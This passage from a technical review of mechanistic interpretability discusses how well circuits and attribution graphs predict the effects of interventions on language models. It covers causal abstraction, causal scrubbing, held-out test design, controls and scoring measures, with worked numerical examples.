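The condensed circuits also predict which prompts the original model gets wrong. Senthil Kumar measured this with a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The condensed circuits had a median score of 0.894, compared with 0.645 for ordinary circuits cut to the same size. This comparison puts the ordinary circuits at a disadvantage, because they may no longer work after being cut so far. At full size, their median was 0.981.

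On IOI in GPT-2 small, condensation left 58 connections and 24 heads, compared with 256 connections and 61 heads for an ordinary circuit of the same accuracy. The most direct evidence comes from an intervention in which Senthil Kumar replaced the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers with the one from another prompt, then checked whether the answer changed as Wang and colleagues' account implies.

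| Where the swap was made | Share of prompt pairs with the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Condensed circuit | 93.0% |
| Ordinary circuit of the same accuracy | 73.5% |
| Unmodified GPT-2 small | 64.5% |

So an account written for the original GPT-2 small fits the condensed circuit better than it fits the original. Someone using the condensed circuit to predict how often this swap works in the original would expect about 93%, but the actual rate is about 64%.

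Some of that gap may come from isolating the circuit rather than from retraining. The condensed circuit runs alone, whereas the unmodified model has other routes open that can carry the old signal. The ordinary circuit also runs alone, but without retraining, and its result falls between the two. Testing the adapted model with all its connections open would help to separate the two causes. Interventions closer to the output did not help to separate them, because swapping the name movers' own outputs gave the predicted answer at least 98.5% of the time in all three cases.

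Measuring the circuit's size as "58 connections" also leaves out the computation inside each head and MLP block, and the adapter, which adds 2.36 million weights to GPT-2 small. Training can therefore move complexity from the connections into the components, where it isn't counted.

This matters little to someone willing to use the adapted model in place of the original, because the small circuit then explains the model in use. However, the adapted model performs somewhat worse, with a median rise of 9% in perplexity on Wikipedia text and a drop of 5 to 7 percentage points on a test of guessing the last word of a passage. For a model already in use, a condensed circuit is better treated as a source of hypotheses to test in the original.

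### A chain of features that collapses into one layer

Simplifying the steps of a computation can also change their order. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic build a more readable replacement model, trained to imitate parts of the original. It uses features in place of the original's MLP blocks. Features are units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Copenhagen. The researchers use the replacement model to draw an attribution graph, which shows the estimated influences among the features active on one prompt.

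If each feature can write only to the output of its own layer, the graph may contain a long chain in which a Copenhagen feature in each layer activates another in the next. If a feature can write directly to all later layers, the chain collapses into one layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, and it may also be more accurate if the later features were only passing on the first one's signal. But if the original model builds up the signal step by step, the shorter graph gets the causal order wrong. Blocking the signal halfway up the original model would then weaken everything above that point, but the shorter graph can't represent this intervention because it has no intermediate steps.

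Matching outputs are consistent with each of these possibilities, which is one reason Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs with interventions on the original model. Gauderis and colleagues describe a trade-off that makes the problem hard to avoid. Methods that replace a model one part at a time keep the link to each original part, but they can't represent a unit of computation that spans several layers. Attribution graphs can, but Gauderis and colleagues classify them as a method in which the replacement only has to match the model as a whole, so a particular part of the original may have no counterpart.

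### The case for compression

Some people think compression is all there is to understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) traces this view through computer science and philosophy, and quotes the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's dictum that "comprehension is compression". The argument is that you don't need to store anything you can predict. The string ABABABAB shrinks to "repeat AB" because it has a pattern, and a string with no pattern won't shrink. Johannes Kepler could reduce two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws only because he had found regularities in the planets' motion.

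The minimum description length principle turns this into a rule for choosing between descriptions. It favours the description M that gives the smallest value of

L(M) + L(D | M)

where L is length in bits, D is the data, and the second term is the cost of correcting whatever M gets wrong. A description that misses a pattern needs many corrections, and one that contains needless detail is long to begin with. This deals with the lookup table, which is short for twenty prompts but grows with every new one.

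Work on small transformers provides evidence for this view. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained models to output the largest of a few numbers, then looked for mathematical proofs that the models reach at least a certain accuracy. Running a model on every possible input gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works, but the resulting proof is very long. A shorter proof has to use some structure in the weights. Across 102 proof strategies, they found that shorter proofs seemed to need, and to provide, more mechanistic understanding, and that more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees. Each step of a proof also has to follow from the model's actual weights, so a proof can't be about the wrong model, as a student model can.

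Gauderis and colleagues make compression the goal of interpretability, provided the explanation stays faithful. They define a compressive refinement as a rewriting of the model into parts that take fewer bits to describe but compute the same function. Their example is a small classifier that takes 64 inputs and scores a picture for two animals and two colours. At 8 bits per weight and 16 per component or wire, describing it as a single block takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into an animal part and a colour part, with four numbers passed from the animal part to the colour part, reduces this to 1,824. Those four numbers don't affect the colour scores, so removing the link reduces the total to 1,744. This last description is the shortest, and the only one that shows that the model handles animals and colours separately.

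Queloz and Beckmann think that understanding a subject means having a mental model of its structure. Such a model makes compression possible, but they don't accept that understanding is compression. They imagine a stenographer who rewrites Brahe's catalogue in shorthand. The result is shorter, but it exploits patterns in the notation and can't be used to predict where Venus will be next month. The same data can be compressed using quite different structures, so a description's length doesn't establish which structure it has captured.

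### When the data include interventions

A defender of compression can reply that the bad cases above all used the wrong data. If a description must also reproduce the results of interventions on the model, a student or a leaky circuit will need so many corrections that the description is no longer short.

The toy model from earlier, y = 2a + 2b − c, shows how this works. Suppose that each coefficient costs 8 bits, and so does each correction. The rival account y = 3a is cheaper to write down and is correct when all three inputs are 1, so on normal runs the principle prefers it. The lengths change as the data come to include runs with some inputs set to zero:

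| Data to reproduce | Bits with y = 3a | Bits with y = 2a + 2b − c |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run only | 8 | 24 |
| Normal run, and b set to zero | 16 | 24 |
| Normal run, and each input set to zero in turn | 32 | 24 |
| Every combination of inputs at 1 or 0 | 56 | 24 |

If the data include enough interventions, the shortest description is the one whose parts match the model's. The compression view holds in this form, and its more careful defenders already allow for it. Gauderis and colleagues note that measuring the mismatch over the results of interventions makes an explanation causally faithful, and Queloz and Beckmann count the ability to answer "what if" questions as a sign of understanding.

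The 13 flyvis circuits with no path would fail immediately. Switching off the photoreceptors should remove the full model's response to the stripes, but with the replacement currents held fixed, it wouldn't change the output of those circuits.

The classifier example has a less obvious weakness. Suppose the colour part uses two of the four numbers from the animal part, but their effects cancel out on every picture. Cutting the link still saves 80 bits and reproduces every output. But ablating one of the two numbers in the original would change the colour score, while the shorter description predicts no change. Gauderis and colleagues' strict definition of a refinement, which compares the two models part by part, would rule out the shorter description. The looser version they allow in practice compares only the overall outputs, so it would rule it out only if those outputs included the results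 of such ablations.

Even with interventions added, a few failed forecasts may not outweigh a large reduction in length elsewhere. In the second row of the toy table, the wrong formula still gives the shorter description although it has already failed once. Gauderis and colleagues avoid this by first setting a limit on the error and then minimising length within it. However, they apply the limit to each part, and small errors in many parts can add up to a large error in the whole. Gross and colleagues ran into a version of this problem and named compounding errors as a main obstacle to short proofs.

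The replacement rule matters here too. Dhawan compared estimates of each connection's importance with the true effect of replacing it with an average from other clips. Estimates designed for replacement with zeros had an average rank correlation of only 0.126 with the true effects, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Estimates designed for replacement with averages reached 0.872. The mismatched estimates were still good at picking out the most important connections, but they were nearly useless for ranking all 604 by effect.

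A description can also overfit the interventions used to choose it, so it still needs testing on held-out ones. Queloz and Beckmann make the general point that people want to predict future data but can learn only from past data, so they may rely on coincidences that don't last.

If two descriptions predict new interventions equally well, length is a sensible but not decisive reason to choose between them. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of propositional logic, which can be rebuilt from a single connective meaning "not both". That shortens the list of basic symbols, but it makes even "A or B" awkward to write and ordinary reasoning harder. Gauderis and colleagues include a rule in their theory that a shorter description of a model is an improvement only if the savings in length outweigh any added difficulty in interpreting the parts. They can measure length in bits, but they acknowledge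 that the difficulty depends on the reader.

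## How does a circuit yield a prediction, and how is the prediction scored?

Researchers can compare two circuits by their predictions only if each circuit implies a definite result for an intervention that nobody has run yet. How much a circuit implies depends on how much its discoverers wrote down. Suppose a researcher is about to ablate one of the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts.

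If she has only the list of the circuit's 26 heads, she can expect ablating the head to have some effect, because it is on the list, but she can't tell the direction or size of that effect. She can predict most firmly that ablating the other 118 heads will change little.

If she also has a weight for each connection, she can predict a number. For example, adding up EAP's estimates for the head's outgoing connections gives an estimate for the whole head, say −0.8.

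A researcher who has an algorithm can use it to predict the model's answer after a swap. For example, if the S-inhibition heads carry the signal from a prompt that repeats "Mary", she can predict that the model will answer "John". But she can't use the algorithm to predict how much the logit difference will change. Weights and an algorithm therefore yield different kinds of predictions, and an explanation that has both is easier to test.

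### Swapping the carry digit

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated system, including how the system responds to interventions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out a general version in *Causal Abstraction*, which requires a network, an algorithm with named variables, and an alignment that assigns a set of the network's activations to each variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same result as changing the activations assigned to it.

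The usual check is an interchange intervention, which gives a variable the value it would have had on a different input. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues use it to test whether language models add two-digit numbers as children do on paper, by carrying a one. To add 17 and 25, you add 7 and 5 to get 12, write down the 2 and carry the 1, then add 1 + 2 + 1 to get 4, so the answer is 42. In 30 + 47 there is nothing to carry. The test goes like this:

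1. Run the model on "30+47=" (the source) and save the activations that supposedly hold the carry digit.
2. Run it on "17+25=" (the base), but overwrite those activations with the saved ones.
3. Make the same change in the algorithm to get the prediction. With a carry of 0, the tens digit is 1 + 2 = 3, so the answer should be 32.
4. Check whether the model outputs 32.

The first two steps are ordinary activation patching, and the algorithm adds a specific prediction. This pair of sums is a good choice because 32 is the right answer to neither. If the activations had nothing to do with the sum, the model would still output 42, and if they held the whole answer, it would output 77. Another of MIB's examples, with 17+75 as the base and 11+71 as the source, is less informative. Removing the carry turns 92 into 82, but 82 is also the answer to 11+71, so the pair can't distinguish activations that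 hold the carry from activations that hold the whole answer.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. Geiger and colleagues point out that the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy if the base and the source are always the same input, since the swap then changes nothing. An algorithm can therefore match the network's output on every input when nothing is swapped and still score badly when the base and the source differ.

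The score also depends on which swaps go into it. Geiger and colleagues' definition of an approximate abstraction leaves three things to choose: a measure of how similar two results are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. Their toy example is small enough to test every combination without sampling. A small hand-built network takes two pairs of shapes and outputs True if both pairs match or neither does. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source for changing one intermediate result and 531,441 for changing both. The algorithm predicts the output correctly every time. For a language model, a score of 95% covers only the sampled swaps, and it could be much lower for swaps that were rare in the sample.

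An algorithm does not give a prediction for every intervention. The alignment assigns meanings only to activations that occur on some input, so that certain patterns mean "carry 1" and others mean "carry 0". Setting the activations to zero or doubling them may produce a pattern that means neither. To predict the effects of such changes, a researcher also needs numerical weights.

### Causal scrubbing

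In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* extended swapping to test a whole explanation. An explanation of this kind implies that many swaps should make no difference, and causal scrubbing performs as many of them as possible in the same run. Suppose a model takes three numbers, and the explanation is that component A checks whether the first is above 3, component B checks whether the second is, and component C doesn't matter. The first number is above 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should work equally well on the other. C's activation can come from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output, replacing each activation with a randomly chosen permitted one, and then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

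Redwood Research uses resampling for this because describing a component as unimportant usually means that it carries no relevant information about the current input. The model could still fail if the component were removed.

One test used a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Scores were scaled so that 100% is the normal model's performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels. One claim identified three heads that pass information to the output, and two more detailed claims described how those heads work. The first claim scored 88% when combined with one of the detailed claims and 84% with the other. All three together scored 72%. The full explanation allowed so many swaps that a single run could combine activations from 51 inputs.

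In another test, a simple account of the induction heads in a two-layer model scored only 35%, a clear failure of its prediction. The researchers then revised the account, for instance by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, and it scored 86%. The 86% is weaker evidence because they had used the same score to guide their revisions. Testing the revised account would require new swaps.

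Causal scrubbing tests only the prediction of "no change", so an explanation can pass without getting the direction or size of any real effect right. False explanations sometimes pass too. If two properties always occur together in the data, the method can't establish which one a component detects. An explanation that leaves out heads that lower the right answer's logit, such as IOI's negative name movers, can look complete because scrubbing those heads improves performance and makes up for losses elsewhere. One of the method's authors later wrote that its main contribution was a set of negative results about interpretability, and that these results led the team to abandon that line of research.

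### MIB's causal-variable track

The carry test is part of one of MIB's two public competitions. Entrants submit a location in the model, such as the residual stream at a certain layer and token, and a way of picking out the part of the activations there that holds a given variable. A server scores the entry on a private test set, as it does for circuits.

Mueller and colleagues supplied the first entries. Their best method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns directions in activation space by training them until swaps along them have the results that the algorithm predicts. It worked well on multiple-choice questions, for which the algorithm finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. On simple questions about an object's colour, swapping the position gave the predicted answer at least 91% of the time in the best layer of each of three models.

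The carry digit was much harder to find. In Google's Gemma-2, no method did better than chance. In Llama-3.1, DAS got 54% of the swaps right on average across layers and 65% in the best layer, though the 65% is bound to be somewhat inflated because it is the highest of many scores. The methods may have done poorly because the models don't carry a one at all, or because they store the digit in a form that these methods can't isolate.

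For IOI, the prediction is a number instead of an answer. Mueller and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the logit difference from two facts about the repeated name: which name it is and where it appears. They then swapped each fact separately in the S-inhibition heads. With DAS, the mean squared error was 2.20 for the position and 2.08 for the name, so a typical prediction was wrong by about 1.5. Whether that is good is hard to judge without knowing the error from predicting no change.

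The swaps in the private test set differ from the training swaps only in their inputs, and DAS trains directly on the results of such swaps. A high score therefore gives little reason to expect correct predictions for a different kind of intervention.

### The test, step by step

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, cite recent work that calls for falsifiable and reproducible claims about interpretability. A test on held-out interventions makes a claim about a circuit falsifiable in this way:

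1. **Fix the intervention family.** State which components may change, at which positions, how strongly and under which replacement rule, along with the prompts and the metric. For example, the family might be the mean ablation of any one or two of the 26 IOI heads, at every position, measured by the average logit difference. That makes 26 single ablations and 325 pairs.
2. **Split it.** Put the single ablations and 100 of the pairs into the first part, and hold out the other 225 pairs.
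3. **Find the circuit** using only the first part. This includes choosing its size and setting any adjustable numbers.
4. **Freeze it,** together with the rule that turns it into predictions.
5. **Write down the predicted effect,** with its sign, for every held-out intervention. Do the same for the controls described below.
6. **Run the held-out interventions** on the full model.
7. **Score the predictions** with measures chosen in advance, and report all of them.

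The choice of intervention family determines what a successful prediction can show. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that every claim about a model's internals should name its intervention class, the set of manipulations the claim concerns. They give the analogy of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, two circuits may give identical predictions for every mean ablation but different ones for a swap.

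Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They judged that a reader could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported, although they attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. For example, an experiment may show that ablating a circuit in one way changes the model's behaviour on a particular set of prompts, but calling the circuit "the mechanism" makes a claim about a much larger class of interventions.

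*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), a benchmark for estimates that guide interventions, requires researchers to fix the targets, splits and interventions before they measure held-out performance. It also requires measurements that exercise the effect in question. If two heads interact but almost no measurement changes both, the test can't assess a prediction about the interaction. Erramilli also found that an estimate can get an ablation's average effect right while the effect varies widely from prompt to prompt. Researchers should therefore state whether the predictions in step 5 are for each prompt or for the average.

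An experiment in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) follows most of these steps. Learning systems run interventions on their own components and then predict the results of other interventions. The researchers held out half of the candidate interventions of one type using a hash function, which sorts items in an arbitrary but repeatable way, so that they couldn't pick the easy ones. After a pilot with five random seeds, they fixed four hypotheses and tested them on 20 new seeds. One hypothesis was that measuring some pairs of components, as well as single ones, would reduce the error on held-out interventions.

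A score fixed in advance can prove inconvenient. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how models explain their own answers, chose a primary measure that turned out to be too coarse, with nearly all values exactly zero. The paper bases its conclusions on another measure but does not relabel that one as primary. This second measure is useful for signed predictions. It expresses the effect of an intervention as a fraction of the effect of changing the prompt, so 1 means the intervention moved the output as far as the new prompt would, and a negative value means it moved the output in the opposite direction.

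### What can be new about an intervention

Held-out interventions can differ from the earlier ones in several distinct ways. The examples below assume that a researcher found the IOI circuit by mean-ablating single heads at all positions.

| What is new | Example | What the prediction depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Ablate a head that she had not ablated before | The weight or role that the circuit assigns to that head |
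| Combination | Ablate an S-inhibition head and an induction head together | How the two effects combine |
| Replacement rule | Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | What information the head carries |
| Strength | Move the activation only halfway to its average | Whether the effect grows in proportion to the change |
| Position | Ablate the head only at the second "John" | Where in the prompt the head does its work |
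| Task | Ablate the same heads on Greater-Than prompts | Whether the heads have the same role elsewhere |

A circuit may do well on some of these and badly on others, so researchers should report the results separately. Joint interventions and new tasks are demanding enough to need their own discussion in later sections, which also cover preregistered tests.

Some apparently new interventions can also be predicted from earlier results without understanding the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares mean ablation with zero ablation of the same circuits. If the two gave nearly the same results for every circuit, anyone who had seen one set of results could predict the other. Similarly, someone who knows an intervention's effects at half and full strength can guess its effect at three-quarters strength by drawing a curve through them.

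### Leakage between the two parts

A prediction is only a test if the first part of the split doesn't reveal the results of the second. A random split often does reveal them, because many interventions have similar effects. For example, the IOI circuit has eight backup name movers that do much the same job. If the first part contains the ablations of five of them, their average is probably a good prediction for the other three, even without a circuit. Holding out all eight makes the test harder, because the researcher then has to derive their effects from the rest of the circuit.

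Held-out interventions also become part of the search if a researcher tries twenty circuits on them and reports the best. A private test set like MIB's makes this difficult, but entrants who submit many times can still learn something from each score.

The replacement values can also leak, as they did in the flyvis circuits that had no path from input to output. One version of this problem is simple to check for. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) computed their averages from images that were also in their evaluation set. They then rescored every effect on the 48,000 images not used in any average, and no effect changed by more than 0.024 percentage points.

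Prior knowledge is harder to exclude. In 2022, Wang and colleagues published many of the effects of ablating IOI heads. A researcher who predicts those effects now may be remembering them, and a language model trained on the paper may have memorized them. Interventions with no published results are safer.

### Controls

Accurate predictions are only weak support for a circuit if a simpler method predicts equally well. The simplest method is to predict that every intervention will have no effect, which is often nearly right because most components of a large model matter little for any one task. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* also compares its method with random rankings, with rankings by weight size, activation size and gradient, and with the sum of the effects of single ablations.

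Random sets of components are a common control. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) added noise to the features in a circuit, then added the same amount of noise to an equal number of features outside it. The noise inside the circuit changed the model's predictions much more at all four noise levels. But this was an easy comparison, because the outside features had zero importance by the score used to build the circuit. The result confirms the prediction that follows from a bare list of the circuit's parts, which is that parts outside the circuit matter less. It doesn't test the differences among the parts inside.

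Matching the number of components is also a loose control. An ablation may do damage just because it pushes the residual stream far from its usual values, regardless of what the component was computing. To separate this effect from the loss of the component's computation, Kousar and Zia use a size-matched null. They take the change that a mean ablation would make to a block's output, shuffle its values across channels, and add the result at the same place. The change keeps its size and location but is no longer related to what the block computed.

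Kousar and Zia tried this on image classifiers, using 50,000 images. In the smallest MambaVision model, which combines attention and Mamba layers, the real and shuffled ablations did almost the same damage. The 90% interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 percentage points of accuracy, well inside the margin of 0.10 points they had set after a pilot and before the main runs. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, the real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled ones, so the test can detect a difference. The MambaVision result is partly because removing one of the model's blocks lowers accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, which leaves little room for a difference. Still, someone could predict the effects in that model well by knowing only how large each change is and where it enters.

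The most demanding control is a first-order gradient estimate. EAP ranks connections with the same calculation, which works for any activation and needs no circuit. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested it on features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of many features. The study used four model-autoencoder pairs, selected features on 7,063 prompts, and ran the interventions on 1,755 others. When ablating a single feature had a nonzero effect, the gradient correctly predicted the effect's direction in 91% to 97% of cases.

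Predictions from probes, which rely on how features and outputs vary together across prompts, gave the right direction in only 17% to 35% of cases. This is worse than a coin toss, probably because the probes use only the last token and so predict exactly zero for features that are inactive there. A circuit that gets 85% of the directions right looks excellent compared with the probes but poor compared with the gradient, so the choice of control strongly affects how a circuit's score is judged.

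Guo and colleagues give one example in which the size of the change in activations would have been a misleading guide to its effect on the output. Gemma-2 completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Ablating one feature raised this probability to 0.403. Ablating another changed the activations four times as much but barely affected the probability. The gradient had predicted both results closely. The researchers chose the example after seeing the results, so it shows only that this can happen.

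A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, so its advantage should shrink as interventions get stronger or involve parts that compensate for each other. A circuit has the best chance of improving on the gradient's predictions in those cases.

When a person or a language model makes the predictions, the control is a forecaster with less information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests testing whether a graph of connections improves predictions over descriptions of the individual features alone. *Predictive Credit* (2026), which studies machine-learning experiments rather than circuits, adds a second control, a forecaster given a false explanation of the same kind. A language model predicted how much a certain change to the inputs would improve the accuracy of a small learning system. Its average error was 6.4 percentage points when it had only a description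 of the task, 3.8 when it also had the true mechanism, and 8.2 when it had a false one. The notes on the mechanism gave strong hints about the direction of the effect, so this was mainly a check that the scoring method works, but it does rule out the possibility that any plausible-sounding explanation would have helped.

### Four measures of a prediction

Once the predicted and actual effects are both available, four measures cover different aspects of the match:

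- **Sign accuracy** is the share of non-zero predictions that have the right direction.
- **Spearman correlation** compares the order of the predictions with the order of the results. It is 1 if the orders are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.
- **Calibration slope** is the number by which to multiply all the predictions to bring them as close as possible to the results. If the predictions are p and the results are a, it is Σ(p × a) / Σp². A slope of 1 means that the scale is right, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too large.
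- **Skill** compares the squared errors with those of always predicting zero:

skill = 1 − Σ(a − p)² / Σa²

A perfect set of predictions has a skill of 1. A skill of 0 means the predictions are no better than predicting "no effect", and a negative skill means they are worse.

The table applies these to five made-up interventions, with effects measured in logit difference.

| Intervention | Predicted | Actual | Squared error | Squared error of predicting 0 | Squared error after halving the prediction |
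|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | −1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| D | +0.5 | +0.2 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| E | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.1225 |
| Total | | | 1.62 | 1.42 | 0.145 |

Three of the four non-zero predictions (A, B and D) have the right sign, so sign accuracy is 75%. The predicted order matches the actual order except that C and E are swapped, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.90. But the skill is 1 − 1.62/1.42 = −0.14, so predicting zero every time would have given a smaller squared error.

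The calibration slope is 2.65/5.5, or 0.48, so the predictions are about twice as large as they should be. Halving them doesn't change their signs or order, but it raises the skill to 1 − 0.145/1.42 = 0.90.

But the researcher can't halve the predictions after seeing these results. The slope of 0.48 comes from the held-out interventions, so she would be using the test results to improve the predictions. She has to fix the scale on the first part of the split. If the predictions on that part were also about twice as large as they should be, she can halve them before the test and report the 0.90. If the scale was right on the first part, she has to leave the predictions as they are, with a skill of −0.14. She has then learned that the circuit gets the order right but that its scale doesn't carry over to the new interventions.

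Erramilli followed this rule with 12 small transformers that had learned the same type of task. A process repeatedly adjusted a model's activations to reach a target, and a formula predicted how far from the target it would end up. The unadjusted formula predicted the right sign in 96% of conditions. Erramilli then fitted an intercept and a slope on 11 of the models, tested the adjusted formula on the twelfth, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. The average error was 0.063, compared with 0.302 and 0.367 for two simpler formulas.

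Skill can also be measured against a stronger baseline than a prediction of zero. Suppose a gradient estimate had a total squared error of 0.20 on the five interventions. Its own skill would be 0.86, which makes the circuit's 0.90 less impressive. Replacing 1.42 with 0.20 in the formula gives the circuit a skill of about 0.28 relative to the gradient, which better measures what the circuit adds.

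Squared errors give a lot of weight to large effects. Intervention A accounts for 1.00 of the 1.42 in the zero column, and leaving it out lowers the skill of the halved predictions from 0.90 to 0.65. Sign accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it counts a small effect as much as a large one. Also, if nearly every ablation in the family lowers the score, predicting a drop every time gets nearly every sign right.

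A prediction of exactly zero, like the one for C, needs its own scoring rule, because a measured effect is unlikely to be exactly zero. The researcher can set a margin around zero in advance, as Kousar and Zia did, and count the prediction as correct if the effect falls inside it. The prediction for C would pass with a margin of 0.15 but fail with one of 0.05.

Five interventions are also too few to prove much. A random ordering would get a Spearman correlation of 0.90 or more about 4% of the time, because 5 of the 120 possible orders score that high. Guessing each sign by coin toss would get at least three out of four right 31% of the time. A family with hundreds of held-out interventions reduces the role of luck, but by less if many of them involve the same few heads.

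## How well do circuits predict the effect of changing one part?

Circuits and attribution graphs are fairly good at ranking single interventions by how much they will change the model. Only a few studies have checked the direction of the change, and most of their predictions had the right sign. Predictions of size are much less reliable, except for very small changes. Most of this evidence comes from graphs of features, not from circuits made of attention heads.

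### Influence in an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues ran the most detailed tests. Each of their attribution graphs describes a replacement model adjusted to a single prompt. They fix the replacement model's attention patterns at the values from the original model's run on that prompt, and add back whatever its features fail to reconstruct. This makes its output on that prompt match the original model's exactly. Because the match is built in, it isn't evidence for the graph, so they test the graph by intervening on the original model.

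An edge in the graph shows how much one feature adds to another feature's input, and it can be positive or negative. But one feature can also affect another through a chain of others, so the researchers calculate an influence score that covers every path:

1. Replace each edge weight with its absolute value.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their total, so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
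3. Multiply the weights along each path between two nodes, and add up the results for all the paths.

The entries of A cover paths of one step, those of A² cover paths of two steps, and so on. The total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The shortcut on the right works because multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels every term except I.

Taking absolute values loses more than the sign. Suppose feature P contributes +3 to feature Q and the prompt's tokens contribute +1, while P contributes +2 to the output logit and Q contributes −2. In absolute terms, P supplies 0.75 of Q's input, and P and Q each supply 0.5 of the logit's. P's influence on the logit is 0.5 directly plus 0.75 × 0.5 through Q, or 0.875 in total, while Q's is 0.5.

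Ablating P removes its +2 contribution to the logit, but it also reduces Q's input from 4 to 1. If Q's activation is proportional to its input, Q's contribution shrinks from −2 to −0.5, so the logit falls by only 0.5 overall. Ablating Q raises the logit by 2. In this example, the influence score ranks P above Q, although ablating Q has four times the effect, in the opposite direction.

To test how often influence is a good guide, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts, one at a time. They first used the KL divergence to measure how much each ablation changed the model's next-token probabilities. A feature's influence on the output predicted this effect best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation, so including indirect paths improves the prediction. However, the KL divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether an ablation made the right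 answer more or less likely.

The effect of each ablation was measured as the change in later features' activations, as a fraction of their original values. The Spearman correlation between influence in the graph and this effect was 0.72, averaged over the 20 prompts. Few pairs of features had a large influence and no effect, or the reverse. The graph came from a single ordinary run of the model, so every ablation was a new intervention.

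Influence has no sign, so the researchers compared it with the absolute value of each effect. A graph with every sign reversed, showing excitation as inhibition and vice versa, would also have scored 0.72.

Their ablation method also makes the test easier. They removed each feature's contribution over a range of three layers, starting with its own, and fixed the output of the MLP blocks in that range, so knock-on effects could begin only after those layers. They also held the attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with this setup, experiments are nearly forced to confirm a direct edge, because the graph and the experiment apply the same fixed weights. If A excites B and B excites C, then inhibiting A inhibits B almost automatically, and the real test is whether C and the output change as predicted. The 0.72 correlation covers both direct and knock-on effects, so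 the correlation for knock-on effects alone may well be lower.

In an ordinary ablation, attention heads may also start to attend to different tokens. Neither the graphs nor the measurements include this change, so 0.72 probably overestimates how well the graphs would predict ordinary ablations. Distance could also account for part of the correlation, since a feature probably has both more influence in the graph and a larger measured effect on nearby features. The researchers compared the graphs with other predictors for effects on the output, but not for effects on other features.

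Their case studies did test the direction of effects. One used the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the graph, some features compute the last digit of the sum while others estimate its size. Reversing the features for numbers ending in 6 suppressed the later features for a sum ending in 5 and left those for a sum near 92 mostly intact, as the graph implied. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for numbers ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which features would be affected, but it did not reliably predict the exact answer.

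### How errors grow from layer to layer

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the replacement model as a whole. They made the same change to the activations of the replacement model and the original model at a single token position, then compared the effects in each later layer. Some changes altered an earlier feature, some pushed the activations in a direction to which a feature is especially sensitive, and others pushed them in a random direction.

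One layer after the change, the effects in the original and replacement models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. If the researchers normalised it by the squared size of the effect in the original model, as is usual, the replacement model has a skill of about 0.6, which is much better than predicting no change.

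At this distance, most of the error comes from predicting the wrong direction. With a cosine similarity of 0.8, even a prediction of the ideal size has a normalised error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which is already close to 0.4.

Errors compound over more layers. The predicted direction of the change gets gradually worse, but its predicted size can become extremely inaccurate, and replacement models with more features do worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that normalisation is responsible. The original model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's current size before each component reads it, which limits how far a disturbance can grow. The replacement model always divides by the value from the undisturbed run, so it lacks this limit.

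They repeated the test with features that write only to their own layer, which produce long chains like the Copenhagen one. The error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest replacement models it built up slightly faster over several layers.

The case studies also had trouble with the size of effects. Setting a feature's activation to zero often had too little effect to change the model's answer, so the researchers replaced it with a negative multiple of itself. On a prompt where the model completes the acronym "DAG", reversing the single feature for "say something with A in the middle" had only a minor effect, and they had to multiply its activation by −5 to see a clear one. They also chose the range of layers for each group of features by looking for the largest effect on the output. These methods are reasonable for finding out whether a pathway exists, but they don't test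 predictions of how large an effect will be.

### Knocking out heads and MLP blocks

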